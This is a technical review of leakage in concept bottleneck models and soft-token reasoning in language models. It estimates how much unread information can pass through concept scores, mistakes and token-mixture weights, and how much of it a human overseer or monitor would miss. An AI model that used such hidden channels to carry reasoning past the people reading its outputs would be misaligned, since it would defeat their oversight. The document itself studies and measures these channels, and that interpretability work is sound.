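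The fixed table limits what irrelevant concepts can do, but the claim to have eliminated leakage is too strong. Despite the paper's title, SupCBM adds up probabilities, so its concepts are soft. The error in the answer also trains the concept layer directly. A network that recognises a goldfish by any means can lower its loss by raising the scores of all the goldfish concepts, whether or not the picture shows them. The removal test can't rule this out, because such a model's accuracy would also collapse without those concepts. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, SupCBM's accuracy was 70.11%, compared with 70.10% for a classifier that used the image features without any concepts. A concept layer that blocked much of the information in the image features would probably have lowered accuracy.

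Schoen, Abeloos and Herbin (2025) have since proposed a more direct metric, Irrelevant Concept Contribution, in *Measuring and Addressing Information Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*.

### How much fits into the mistakes

Relevant, accurate and strictly yes-or-no concepts still make some mistakes, and the pattern of mistakes can carry information. The following estimate of how much comes from none of these papers. Suppose a model predicts 112 bird concepts and gets each one wrong 4% of the time, about the error rate of a good recent model. The uncertainty about whether one label is wrong is

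H(0.04) = −0.04 log₂ 0.04 − 0.96 log₂ 0.96 ≈ 0.24 bits

If the mistakes in the 112 labels are independent of one another, they can encode up to 27 bits per image. Identifying one of 200 species takes only log₂ 200, or 7.6 bits. The choice of which two labels to get wrong would be enough to identify the species, because there are 6,216 possible pairs, and 98% of the labels would still be correct.

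The 27 bits are an upper limit, and the usable amount is smaller. f doesn't receive the true labels, so it can use a mistake only if the mistake is detectable from the concepts themselves, for example when a bird appears to have a breast that is both solid and multi-coloured. The bird labels already identify the species, so extra information about it would help little. The capacity for extra information matters more when the concept set is incomplete.

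Only some training regimes can use this room. With independent training, some of g's mistakes may correlate with the answer, but neither network has learned to use them. With sequential training, f trains on g's rounded predictions, so it can learn to use any regular mistakes g makes. If g often gives one species of gull the wrong bill shape, f can learn that this bill shape suggests that gull. But g has finished training by then and can't adapt its mistakes to f.

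Joint training can create the mistakes. Rounding normally prevents this, because a tiny change in a score almost never changes the rounded value, so g gets no useful error signal. But researchers have ways to train through rounding. Havasi and colleagues, for example, trained their side channel by estimating from random samples which yes-or-no values led to better answers.

Rounding increases the concept loss that a leak adds. In the bone-spur example, g would have to push half of the healthy patients' scores above 0.5 to send the same bit. This adds about 0.34 to the average concept loss instead of 0.01, so the leak lowers the total loss only for concept-loss weights below about 2, compared with 68 for soft scores. It would still do so at the weight of 0.01 that Koh and colleagues used for the birds. The leak would be easy to detect, because half of the healthy patients would have a false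 "yes", but a similar amount of information spread over 112 concepts would be much harder to notice.

### Shuffling the labels and revealing them all

The model in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) can be used to check whether joint training exploits a hard layer in practice. It sorts images into hidden groups, each with its own typical combination of concepts. Correcting one concept changes the probabilities of the groups and so updates the other concepts. On the bird data, five corrections raised accuracy to 96.9%, compared with 76.8% for an ordinary hard model.

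Park's model samples a yes-or-no value for each concept but trains everything jointly. It uses a straight-through estimator, which treats the sampling as a smooth function when computing how to adjust the weights, so the error in the answer can reach the concept network. Park also noted that a model that captures dependence between concepts might leak more than one that treats them separately, and ran two tests.

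In the first test, Park gave each training image the concept labels of another image chosen at random and retrained the models. The labels were then useless for predicting the answer, so any accuracy above chance had to come from leakage. On CIFAR-100, where chance is 1%, Park's model and the ordinary hard model both scored 1.0%. A label-free CBM, which passes on continuous concept scores, reached 65.3%, about the same as with correct labels. A stochastic CBM, which also samples yes-or-no concepts, reached 5.0%, which suggests that hard concepts can still leak a little under joint training.

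The second test used models trained on the correct labels and replaced all their predicted concepts with the true ones. Accuracy should rise if f uses the concepts as labelled, and fall if f depends on something else in the layer. On CIFAR-100, the ordinary hard model rose from 62.0% to 75.1%, and Park's model improved too. The label-free model became much less accurate. On CIFAR-10, a similar dataset with ten classes, its accuracy dropped from 86.7% to 77.8% after only 50 of the 143 concepts were replaced. Park's model rose from 87.7% to 89.9% after the same number of replacements.

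These are good results for hard concepts under joint training. In the shuffled test, the layer had 892 yes-or-no units that could have encoded the class, and the error in the answer could propagate back to all of them. The second test is less sensitive, since the gain from correcting many wrong concepts could outweigh the loss of a small leak. Both results may also depend on the weight given to the concept loss. In the main experiments, Park chose weights between 0.1 and 1, at least ten times what Koh and colleagues used for the birds, and a lower weight penalizes informative mistakes less.

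### A captioner that the task cannot train

The surest way to stop the answer from shaping the readable layer is to block the error signal completely. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) does this with ordinary text in place of a concept list. A vision-language model with frozen weights writes captions for each image, usually five. A filter replaces class names and broader category terms with a neutral phrase such as "the object". A separate text classifier then learns to predict the class from the captions alone. It reached 76.9% on the birds and 81.1% on CIFAR-100.

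Cagliyan and colleagues call the design leakage-free by construction. The captioner can't learn a code for this task, because it gets no feedback on the classifier's success. But the classifier may still use more than the meaning of the captions. It trains on the captioner's actual output, as in sequential training, so it can learn from accidental regularities in word choice, length or mistakes. Eight choices between two synonyms are enough to distinguish 200 species. Rewording the captions without changing their meaning would show how much of the accuracy depends on such regularities. The captioner may also recognise a bird, follow the instruction not to name it, and describe the typical member of the species instead of the one in the picture.

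Their intervention experiment doesn't settle this. They added a phrase typical of the correct class to each caption, and accuracy on the 20 most often misclassified bird species rose from 41.7% to 55.5%. This shows that the text affects the prediction, but they had picked those phrases for their influence on the classifier, and adding one isn't the same as correcting an error in the caption.

Freezing the captioner also prevents it from learning which details the task needs. On photographs of 102 kinds of flower, the caption model scored 84.2%, while five soft concept models scored between 94.4% and 99.2%. Those models use different image encoders, so the frozen captions may account for only part of the gap.

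## Penalising the extra information, and the argument for keeping some

Rounding the scores and freezing the captioner both restrict the design to keep extra information out. Another option is to allow soft scores and joint training but penalise the network, during training, for any information beyond the labels.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that the usual concept loss rewards each unit for containing all the information about its concept, but nothing in the objective requires the unit to contain only that information. A single unit could encode the entire image and still satisfy the loss, as long as the concept could be worked out from the unit's value.

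### From an information penalty to a squared distance

To limit the extra information, the Minimal CBM penalises I(Z_j; X | C_j), the information that unit Z_j carries about the image X once the true concept C_j is known. If this quantity is zero, all images with the same label for concept j produce the same distribution of values in unit j, so the unit's value can't be used to tell those images apart.

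To make the penalty computable, Almudévar and colleagues first add noise. The value of each unit is g_j(x), the concept network's output, plus a random number with variance 1. The information can then be written as an average over images and noise:

I(Z_j; X | C_j) = E[log p(z_j | x) − log p(z_j | c_j)]

The first distribution, p(z_j | x), describes the unit's values for one image. It is known, because the designers chose the noise. The second, p(z_j | c_j), describes the values over all images with the same concept label, and computing it would mean averaging over every such image. Almudévar and colleagues therefore bring in a simple distribution of their own choosing, q(z_j | c_j). Adding and subtracting its logarithm gives

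I(Z_j; X | C_j) = E[D(p(z_j | x) ‖ q(z_j | c_j))] − E[D(p(z_j | c_j) ‖ q(z_j | c_j))]

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. A divergence is never negative, so dropping the last term leaves an upper bound on the leakage. This is the variational bound that training pushes down.

For q, they choose a normal distribution with variance 1, centred on a fixed prototype μ(c_j). The prototype is +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The divergence between two normal distributions with variance 1 is half the squared distance between their centres:

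D = ½ (g_j(x) − μ(c_j))²

So a penalty on information becomes a penalty on distance from a prototype. With the factor of one half absorbed into the weight γ, the loss for each training example is

L_Y + λ · Σⱼ L_C + γ · Σⱼ (g_j(x) − μ(c_j))²

Without the noise, a network could make the penalty arbitrarily small by shrinking the differences between its outputs, and f could still tell them apart, as with the scores of 0.001 and 0.003 in the bone-spur example. Suppose g outputs −3.1 for every A patient and −2.9 for every B patient. With noise of variance 1 added to these outputs, f can guess the answer correctly only 54% of the time. To get it right 98% of the time, f needs outputs of −5 and −1, which make the penalty 400 times as large.

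### Leakage and accuracy together

Almudévar and colleagues tested the penalty on tasks where they had deliberately left relevant factors out of the concept set. On MPI3D, a set of images with seven controlled factors, the task was to name an object's shape. They left out the object's horizontal position, which helped with the task, and its vertical position, which didn't, and used the remaining factors as concepts.

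They measured leakage with an uncertainty reduction ratio, which is the share of the uncertainty about an omitted factor that the units remove, beyond what the true concepts remove. Each cell below gives this ratio for the factors relevant to the task, then task accuracy, both in per cent.

| Model | MPI3D | Shapes3D | CIFAR-10 | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No concept training | 35.0 / 100.0 | 45.5 / 100.0 | 19.8 / 72.1 | 3.8 / 77.4 |
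| Ordinary CBM | 28.1 / 99.9 | 18.1 / 100.0 | 18.5 / 73.8 | 3.8 / 77.6 |
| Minimal CBM, weak penalty | 10.7 / 92.7 | 2.5 / 100.0 | 18.0 / 72.4 | 3.4 / 78.3 |
| Minimal CBM, medium penalty | 6.7 / 46.0 | 0.2 / 32.2 | 18.1 / 70.8 | 2.8 / 77.4 |
| Minimal CBM, strong penalty | 0.0 / 24.9 | 0.0 / 30.1 | 17.6 / 70.5 | 2.4 / 73.5 |
| Hard, autoregressive | 28.2 / 24.2 | 18.4 / 29.7 | 18.2 / 68.9 | 3.9 / 75.5 |

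On MPI3D, the strong penalty reduced the ratio from 28.1% to 0.0%, and task accuracy fell from 99.9% to 24.9%. The hard model reached about the same task accuracy as the penalised model, which suggests that the concept labels don't support much higher accuracy. The ordinary CBM therefore got about 75 percentage points of its task accuracy from information outside the concept labels. Concept accuracy didn't reveal this, because every model predicted the MPI3D concepts perfectly.

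The weak penalty on Shapes3D, a similar set of simple 3D scenes, shows that a low ratio can be misleading. The ratio fell from 18.1% to 2.5%, but accuracy stayed at 100%. Models limited to the labels reach only about 30%, so the units must still have carried the answer. The ratio does not reflect this because it covers only the omitted factors, here the floor and wall colours, and not the object's shape, which is the answer.

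On CIFAR-10, the penalty made little difference. Almudévar and colleagues say that complete removal is difficult on varied data and may depend on the capacity of the network. The use of squared distance may be a more specific reason. When the network's prediction of a concept is uncertain, the output with the lowest expected penalty lies between the two prototypes, at 3(2p − 1), where p is the probability that the concept is present. For example, a probability of 0.8 gives an output of 1.8. This output is a soft score, so it can carry information like any other soft score. On MPI3D and Shapes3D, p is almost always close to 0 or 1, so the outputs can lie at the prototypes. On CIFAR-10, the models got about 15% of the concepts wrong. The strongest penalty there was also only a tenth as large as on MPI3D.

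Almudévar and colleagues measured the ratio on the scores before rounding, whereas the hard model's f receives only the rounded values. The ratio of 28.2% on MPI3D, in the last row of the table, seems to support their conclusion that hard models have no systematic advantage over ordinary ones in removing nuisance information, but the hard model's accuracy of 24.2% indicates that the extra information didn't reach the answer. The high ratio is a problem for someone who wants to interpret the unrounded scores, but not for someone who reads the yes-or-no labels that f receives.

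Information that doesn't help with the task was much easier to remove. The ordinary CBM's units reduced uncertainty about vertical position by 7.4% on MPI3D and about orientation by 20.6% on Shapes3D, though neither helped with the answer. The answer loss didn't counteract the penalty here, and both figures fell to 0.0% at every penalty strength.

The prototypes also make interventions better defined. An ordinary CBM that passes on log-odds has no finite value for "certainly present", so researchers usually substitute a high percentile of the values seen in the data. In a Minimal CBM, that value is +3. On CIFAR-10 and the bird dataset, Minimal CBMs with a weak or medium penalty responded best to corrections, while ordinary CBMs sometimes got worse as more concepts were corrected. On a set of animal photographs where all models leaked little, the methods performed almost identically.

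### Leakage estimates and their probes

The uncertainty reduction ratio requires labels for the omitted factors, and designers who had those labels could add the factors to the concept set. Other measures compare the learned scores with the available concept labels.

Parisini and colleagues use two. Their concepts-task leakage score for concept i is

CTL_i = max(0, [I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y)] / H(y))

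where ĉ_i is the learned score and c_i the true label. Their interconcept leakage score makes the same comparison for pairs of concepts, using I(ĉ_i; ĉ_j) and I(c_i; c_j), each divided by a measure of the concepts' entropy.

Espinosa Zarlenga's condition for leakage between concepts is I(Ĉ_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j), where i ≠ j. One printed version has i in every position, giving I(Ĉ_i; C_i) > I(C_i; C_i). This is impossible because the right-hand side equals H(C_i), the total uncertainty about the concept, and no score can remove more than that.

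As they should, the leakage scores of Parisini and colleagues were close to zero for hard models and rose with the damage that leakage did to interventions. For concepts-task leakage, the correlation with that damage ranged from 0.49 on skin lesions to 0.84 on simple 3D shapes. But the leakage scores consider concepts singly or in pairs, so they can miss information that several units carry jointly. Suppose two concept scores each shift slightly up or down, in the same direction for answer A and in opposite directions for answer B. If A and B are equally common, neither shift alone predicts the answer or the other shift. Both leakage scores would then be zero, but f could still recover the answer by comparing the two shifts.

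Makonnen and colleagues avoid this by considering all the concepts at once. They train one classifier to predict the answer from the true concepts, and another to predict it from both the true concepts and the learned scores. The difference between the classifiers' average losses is the estimated leakage, I(y; ĉ | c).

In tests on synthetic data with an adjustable leak, estimates from the XGBoost classifier, which combines many decision trees, followed the true leak most reliably. A small neural network was less stable when the data were noisy, and random forests often gave negative estimates. This can happen even though real leakage is never negative, because the estimate is the difference between two classifiers' losses. Each loss is at least as high as the uncertainty it estimates, and usually higher, so the difference can be too high or too low.

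Such a classifier is called a probe, and a low estimate may only mean that the probe was too weak. The model's own f may be much better at finding the information, particularly after joint training, when g and f have adapted to each other. A probe can also find information that f never uses, as in the hard model on MPI3D. The 0.0% for the Minimal CBM also came from small neural-network probes, but the fall in accuracy supports that figure.

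Parisini and colleagues instead estimate information from the distances between neighbouring data points. This method is biased when representations have many dimensions, so they could not directly compare a vector of 16 numbers with a yes-or-no label, and had to drop the comparison with the true labels when they studied models with vector concepts. Anyone measuring leakage in the much longer vectors of a language model would face the same problem.

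In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) used a cruder check that needs no probe. They replaced the concepts with nonsense. Many recent CBMs compute their concept scores as a linear function of image features, W_c h, and then apply a linear classifier, W_f. The answer is W_f W_c h, so the two matrices act as a single one. With enough concepts, the model can do anything an ordinary linear classifier can, whatever the concepts are called. Models of this kind were over 85% accurate on photographs from 100 classes when the concepts were random strings of letters, and also when they were terms from Roman law.

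### The case for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a model without leakage is usually too inaccurate to be useful, because concept sets are seldom complete. Asking a language model to write the concepts doesn't solve this, since models that use those concepts still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks. It also requires concepts that can be put into words and a general-purpose model that understands the field. User studies suggest that people dislike giving up accuracy for interpretability. So f needs some access to I(Y; X | C), the information about the answer that is in the image but not in the concepts.

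The argument is that this can be harmless if the extra information stays apart from the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga splits each concept's representation into a part that an intervention overwrites, C̄_i, and a residual R_i that it leaves alone, and calls leakage benign if two conditions hold:

- Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The residuals contain everything about the answer that the concepts lack.
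- Localisation: I(Y; C̄_i | R_i, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; C_i | C₋ᵢ). The part that an intervention overwrites contributes what the true concept would contribute, given the rest. (The subscript −i means all the concepts except i.)

These conditions concern the representation. Whether corrections work also depends on how f uses it, so Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training term, L_int, which is the answer loss after every concept has been overwritten with its true value. Under idealised assumptions, the lowest value this loss can reach for a given concept network is

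H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)

Training can't change H(Y | C), so reducing this loss means putting more information about the answer into the residuals. Localisation is harder to train for directly. Espinosa Zarlenga expects it to follow anyway, because networks tend to learn simple solutions, and using the overwritten values is simpler than encoding the same concepts a second time somewhere else.

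The main experiment used the bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 concepts. One model had 500 unlabelled units beside its 22 concept units and was trained with a strong L_int term. The other was an independently trained CBM with no unlabelled units.

| | With 500 unlabelled units and L_int | Independent CBM |
|---|---|---|
| Species right | 73.31% | 47.61% |
| Average concept AUC | 93.65% | 93.90% |

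So the leaky model was far more accurate at naming species and almost as good at predicting concepts. It also responded better to corrections. Without L_int, models with many unlabelled units had hardly responded to them.

Espinosa Zarlenga also checked whether the leaky model used its concepts similarly to the independent model by comparing the weights in their linear f. For each species, an average of 4.31 of the leaky model's five largest weights matched those of the independent model. The average was 4.45 for two independent models trained from different random starting points, and only 2.01 for a leaky model trained without L_int. In another test, an ordinary network trained with L_int but no concept loss learned to respond to interventions on 22 of its units, and those units came to predict their assigned concepts with an average AUC of about 81%.

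This is good evidence against the common claim that leakage must ruin interventions. It is weaker evidence that the concepts explain the answers, because five large weights can agree while 500 smaller ones together decide the outcome. The accuracy gap means that, on at least a quarter of the test images, the leaky model was right and the independent one was wrong.

### Corrections that make the answer worse

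L_int rewards good answers after someone has corrected every concept, but a radiologist would normally correct one or two. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) studies what happens when only some concepts are corrected.

They first proved that a model can come arbitrarily close to meeting both conditions for benign leakage and still get worse when someone corrects it. In their example, the known concept C is 1 if a patient has a bone spur, and U is 1 if the patient has some other, unlabelled condition. Both are equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the answer is C + 10U. The model gets C wrong for 1% of patients. Its unlabelled unit stores whether U differs from the predicted value of C, rather than U itself.

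As long as nobody intervenes, f can recover U perfectly by comparing this unit with the predicted concept. The answer is off by 1 for 1% of patients, so the mean squared error is 0.01. When a radiologist corrects a wrong bone-spur label, the unlabelled unit stays the same, so f compares it with the new label and gets U backwards. The answer is then off by 10 for that patient, and correcting every wrong label raises the mean squared error from 0.01 to 1. Localisation holds exactly in this example, and sufficiency falls short by only 0.08 bits.

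The harm in the theorem can be arbitrarily large, but only because replacing 10 with a bigger number stretches the scale of the answer. The harm in this example is about 4% of the answer's variance, and that share shrinks as the concept predictions improve. L_int would also discourage this solution, because storing U directly would reduce the error after correction to zero. The theorem shows that the two conditions aren't enough by themselves, but experiments are needed to find out whether L_int is enough.

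Verghese and colleagues tested this on the bird photographs, using 80 sets of 50 concepts. For each model, they corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders and recorded the average loss on the test images after each correction. They called an order harmful if the loss at any intermediate point was higher than before the first correction.

With L_int, correcting all 50 concepts reduced the loss on average, but 91.2% of the orders were harmful somewhere along the way. They then added a second term, L_mono, which penalises any single correction that increases the loss:

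L_mono = E[max(0, loss after one more correction − loss before it)]

This reduced the share of harmful orders to 51.4%. Species accuracy barely changed, at 78.21% with L_int alone and 78.11% with both terms. The concept predictions were slightly less accurate than those of a model trained with neither term.

The 91.2% counts any increase, however small. The largest increase averaged only 0.0054 with L_int alone and 0.0004 with both terms. These figures are averages over the test set, so they don't show how often a correction spoils the answer for an individual bird. Harm was more common when the concept set left more of the answer unexplained, the situation benign leakage is meant to handle. Verghese and colleagues suggest that a partial correction creates a combination of concepts and residuals that rarely or never occurred in f's training.

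### What a successful intervention leaves out

Even a model that responds well to every intervention may be relying on leaked information. Parisini and colleagues found an example in concept embedding models, which represent each concept with two vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent". An intervention selects the vector that matches the concept's true label. Both vectors are computed from the image, so both can carry information about the answer. If training includes interventions, the network can improve its score by putting more of this information into the vector it predicts to be the correct one. An intervention then gives f more information about the answer than the concept itself does.

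Parisini and colleagues call this alignment leakage. They detected it on the bird data set and one synthetic task, but not on three other data sets. It was stronger in models trained with more interventions. They conclude that a poor response to interventions is a sure sign of leakage in ordinary CBMs, but a good response doesn't rule it out. This matters for the defence of benign leakage because L_int trains the model on the same test that is supposed to show the leakage is harmless.

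Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that someone who reads a leaky model's concepts can't fully reconstruct its reasoning, but replies that this is true of any model with an incomplete concept set. This conflates whether the concepts determine the correct answer with whether they determine the model's answer. A hard CBM with 22 concepts will often name the wrong species because the labels don't contain enough information. But two birds with the same 22 labels always get the same answer, so a reader can see everything about the image that f used. In the model with 500 unlabelled units, two birds with identical labels can get different answers for reasons a reader can't see.

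For someone who wants to identify birds and occasionally correct the model, 73% accuracy with a partial explanation is clearly better than 48% with a full one. But a partial explanation may not show an overseer whether the model relies on something it shouldn't, because that thing may not be among the named concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga regards worries about such shortcuts as legitimate but sets them aside as a general problem of neural networks, so the defence doesn't cover this kind of oversight.

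Localisation would still help such an overseer, who could switch off the unlabelled units and measure their effect, as with the side channel of Havasi and colleagues. But the overseer could not read what those units contain, and L_int rewards the network for encoding as much information about the answer in them as possible.

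## Soft tokens: reasoning with weighted mixtures of words

Concept sets are seldom complete, but a language model already has a much longer list of labels in its vocabulary, which often has more than 100,000 entries. *Soft Thinking* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) used that list to let models reason in vectors that still correspond to words, without extra training.

At each reasoning step, the model computes its usual probabilities for the next token. Instead of picking one token, it averages the tokens' embeddings, weighted by those probabilities, and takes the average as its next input:

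z = Σᵢ pᵢ eᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of token i, eᵢ is its embedding, and z is the soft token. In practice, the method keeps only the most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. When the most probable token is the end-of-reasoning token, the model switches to ordinary tokens for its answer. Because the model was never trained on such mixtures and can start to repeat itself, a rule called Cold Stop also ends the reasoning after several very confident steps in a row.

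Soft tokens were meant to let a model undecided between "add" and "subtract" carry both options forward. Zhang and colleagues report that they raised the average accuracy of QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, from 83.84% to 86.32% on four maths and science benchmarks, and made its correct solutions 11.6% shorter. About two-thirds of the accuracy gain came from AIME 2024, a competition with only 30 problems.

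They also call the reasoning highly readable, but that depends on what the reader sees. Someone who records every weight sees everything that goes into z, though not how the model uses the weights. If the reader sees only the top token at each step, the text is fluent but the weights are hidden, and they could leak information, as soft concept scores do.

Later steps receive information from earlier ones through the soft token and, as in any transformer, through attention to internal vectors at earlier positions. But the output of the last layer can reach later steps only through the soft token, so any chain of reasoning longer than the network is deep has to pass through it.

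### How much of the hidden state gets through

Coconut feeds the whole hidden state h back into the model, while Soft Thinking feeds back only z. One way to find out how much of h survives is to work out how far z moves when h changes slightly. Zhang and colleagues don't derive this, but it follows from the formula for the probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(wᵢ · h / T) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · h / T)

Here wᵢ is the vector that the output layer uses to score token i, and T is the temperature, a setting that makes the probabilities more even when it is high. Differentiating gives

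∂pᵢ/∂h = pᵢ (wᵢ − w̄) / T

where w̄ is the average output vector, weighted by the probabilities. Multiplying each term by the token's embedding and adding them up gives the sensitivity of z:

dz/dh = (1/T) Σᵢ pᵢ eᵢ (wᵢ − w̄)ᵀ = (1/T) Σᵢ pᵢ (eᵢ − ē)(wᵢ − w̄)ᵀ

The second step subtracts the average embedding ē, which changes nothing because the terms pᵢ (wᵢ − w̄) sum to zero. The last sum is the covariance of the embeddings and the output vectors under p, so

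dz/dh = Cov_p(e, w) / T

If one token has all the probability, the covariance is zero and small changes in h don't affect z. When n tokens share the probability, the covariance has rank at most n − 1, so at most n − 1 independent directions of change in h can move z. The hidden state of QwQ-32B has 5,120 dimensions, but a mixture of 15 tokens responds to changes in at most 14 independent directions at any one step.

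With two tokens, "add" and "subtract", there is a single direction, and the sensitivity is

dz/dh = p(1 − p)(e_add − e_sub)(w_add − w_sub)ᵀ / T

where p is the weight on "add". Suppose h moves along this direction in equal steps, each of which multiplies the odds of "add" by six.

| Odds of "add" | Weight on "add" | Movement of z, as a share of the distance between the two embeddings |
|---|---|---|
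| 1.5 to 1 | 60.0% | starting point |
| 9 to 1 | 90.0% | 30.0% |
| 54 to 1 | 98.2% | 8.2% |
| 324 to 1 | 99.7% | 1.5% |

The top token is "add" in every row, so someone who reads only the top token can't tell a nearly undecided model from an almost certain one. The next step receives a clearly different input in the first two rows and almost the same input in the last two. A model with low entropy, meaning that most of the probability is on one token, can therefore pass little unread information to the next step.

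A lower temperature usually narrows the channel further. Dividing by a smaller T increases the sensitivity, but it also concentrates the probabilities, which reduces the sensitivity by more unless the top tokens are nearly tied.

This differs from the bone-spur model, whose classifier could receive scores as log-odds and easily tell 0.001 from 0.003. In a soft token, the same difference moves z by only 0.2% of the distance between two embeddings. Training could still teach later layers to amplify such small movements. The covariance shows how easily information can get through, but only experiments can show whether a model uses that information.

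### Untrained models mostly follow the top token

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, tried to reproduce the gains of Soft Thinking using Zhang and colleagues' code. They tested three 32-billion-parameter models on eight maths, science and programming benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy when the model samples tokens from its probabilities, when it always takes the top token ("greedy") and when it uses soft tokens.

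| Model | Sampled | Greedy | Soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 78.5% | 71.6% | 72.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 82.4% | 82.6% | 80.1% |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 83.0% | 76.9% | 79.2% |

Soft tokens did worse than sampling in all three models. To find out why, Wu and colleagues collected nearly a million reasoning steps from QwQ-32B and, for each one, compared the model's next-step predictions when it was given the full soft token, only its top token, or only its second token. The predictions with the soft token were almost always nearly identical to those with the top token, and often about as different from those with the second token as two distributions can be.

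This could mean that the second token usually had very little weight. So they also picked steps where the two tokens led to clearly different continuations, set the weights to 60% and 40% by hand, and used vocabulary projection to follow both continuations through the layers. In the first two or three layers, words from both appeared in the projection. After that, the top token's continuation dominated and the other faded, even though the second token had 40% of the weight.

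Wu and colleagues did find steps where the soft token led to a different continuation than the top token alone would have. The text formed by the top tokens also diverged from ordinary greedy text as the reasoning went on. So the weights do have some influence, and small effects can add up over thousands of steps.

In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) reached a similar conclusion by changing one step at a time. Every 50 steps while a model reasoned with soft tokens, they compared keeping the current soft token with replacing it with its top token, leaving all earlier soft tokens unchanged. On 500 maths problems, the internal vectors of QwQ-32B had an average cosine similarity of 0.996 between the two versions, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the vocabulary projections was at most about 0.1,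 and fell to around 0.0001 in the middle layers.

Their figures also show that there was little to transmit. The weights in QwQ-32B's soft tokens had an average entropy of 0.18 nats, about the same as a two-token mixture weighted 96% to 4%. In that mixture, p(1 − p) is about 0.04, a sixth of its maximum. When the weights were more evenly spread, the candidates were often punctuation marks or prepositions, and rarely competing ideas about how to solve the problem.

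Rizvi-Martel and colleagues therefore also built mixtures with equal weights on randomly chosen tokens and fed them to a smaller model, Qwen2-1.5B. However many tokens they mixed, the entropy of the prediction dropped sharply in the last layers. It stayed high in a copy of the network with random weights. They conclude that training on next-token prediction teaches a model to commit to a single token. That seems right, but a confident prediction can still depend on every token in the mixture. The 60/40 experiment is better evidence that the token with less weight has little effect on the prediction.

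Neither study measured whether changing the weights changes the final answer. In both, the model had received only whole tokens during training, so nothing in its training encouraged it to use the weights. These results are a baseline, like those from a concept network trained without using the error in its answer.

### Rewarding answers reached through soft tokens

Reinforcement learning changes this by rewarding whatever reasoning leads to correct answers. It needs some randomness so that the model tries different lines of reasoning and training can favour the successful ones. Plain Soft Thinking always produces the same soft tokens for a given question, so researchers have added randomness in three ways, each of which puts a different kind of pressure on the weights.

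In *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) add random noise to the soft token itself. Training then shifts the model's mixtures towards the noisy vectors that came before correct answers. The reward is 100 for a correct answer, 10 for a wrong answer in the required format and 0 otherwise. They trained Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems.

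The noise vector is roughly a third as long as a typical embedding, but it is spread over about 3,000 dimensions in the smaller Llama model, so very little of it lies along the line between any two embeddings. If those embeddings are roughly at right angles, an ideal decoder could still tell a 60/40 mixture of them from a 61/39 mixture almost nine times out of ten.

In *SofT-GRPO* (Zheng, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the noise goes into the logarithms of the probabilities before mixing:

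yᵢ = exp((log pᵢ + εᵢ) / 0.1) / Σⱼ exp((log pⱼ + εⱼ) / 0.1)

The εᵢ are random numbers from a Gumbel distribution, so token i gets the largest weight with probability pᵢ. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with a small penalty for drifting from the original model. Zheng and colleagues trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and two DeepSeek models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion.

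Their soft tokens usually put almost all the weight on one token. Even when two tokens are exactly tied, the formula gives one of them at least 99% of the weight about 77% of the time. The noise also hides small differences. Going from 60/40 to 61/39 changes the log-odds by 0.04, while the noise in the log-odds has a standard deviation of 1.8, so the model would need a far larger shift to send a reliable signal in one step. When Zheng and colleagues raised the 0.1 in the formula to 0.25, which makes the mixtures softer, training collapsed. They suspect the mixtures had moved outside the region of embedding space the model could interpret.

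*Multiplex Thinking* (Tang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) takes a third approach. At each step, the model draws several tokens at random, three in the main experiments, and averages their embeddings. The experiments use DeepSeek models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and the reward again depends only on whether the answer is correct. As written, the training objective assigns credit to the tokens drawn, not to their exact weights.

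The gains over ordinary reinforcement learning were modest on single attempts:

- Butt and colleagues found about the same accuracy, but more problems solved at least once in 32 attempts. For the smaller Llama model trained on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, that figure was 97.9% with soft training and 94.1% with ordinary training.
- Zheng and colleagues found an average gain of 0.13 percentage points on one attempt and 2.19 points on 32.
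- Tang and colleagues found larger gains on single attempts. Averaged over six benchmarks, accuracy rose from 37.7% to 41.5% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 30.5% to 31.4% for the smaller one.

Tang and colleagues' larger model achieved most of its gain without training, since the untrained model reached 40.5% accuracy when it mixed tokens in the same way. They also limited responses to 4,096 tokens, which favours a method that needs fewer steps. Raising that limit to 5,120 for the untrained model using ordinary tokens increased its accuracy from 35.8% to 39.6%.

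### Running soft-trained models with hard tokens

If training had moved important information into the mixture weights, replacing each mixture with a single token should make the model worse. Butt and colleagues tested this swap on all their models, though they did it to find the most accurate way to use them, not to look for hidden information. The table shows results for soft-trained models on MATH-500, a set of 500 harder problems. "One attempt" compares noise-free soft tokens with greedy hard tokens, and "32 attempts" compares noisy soft tokens with sampled hard tokens.

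| Model and training data | One attempt: soft | One attempt: hard | 32 attempts: soft | 32 attempts: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, GSM8K | 42.0% | 43.5% | 79.6% | 84.8% |
| Llama 3B, MATH | 43.2% | 44.5% | 80.2% | 82.2% |
| Llama 3B, DeepScaleR | 40.9% | 44.7% | 77.9% | 80.6% |
| Llama 8B, GSM8K | 44.3% | 44.7% | 75.4% | 83.9% |
| Qwen 3B, MATH | 54.7% | 54.7% | 80.3% | 84.4% |

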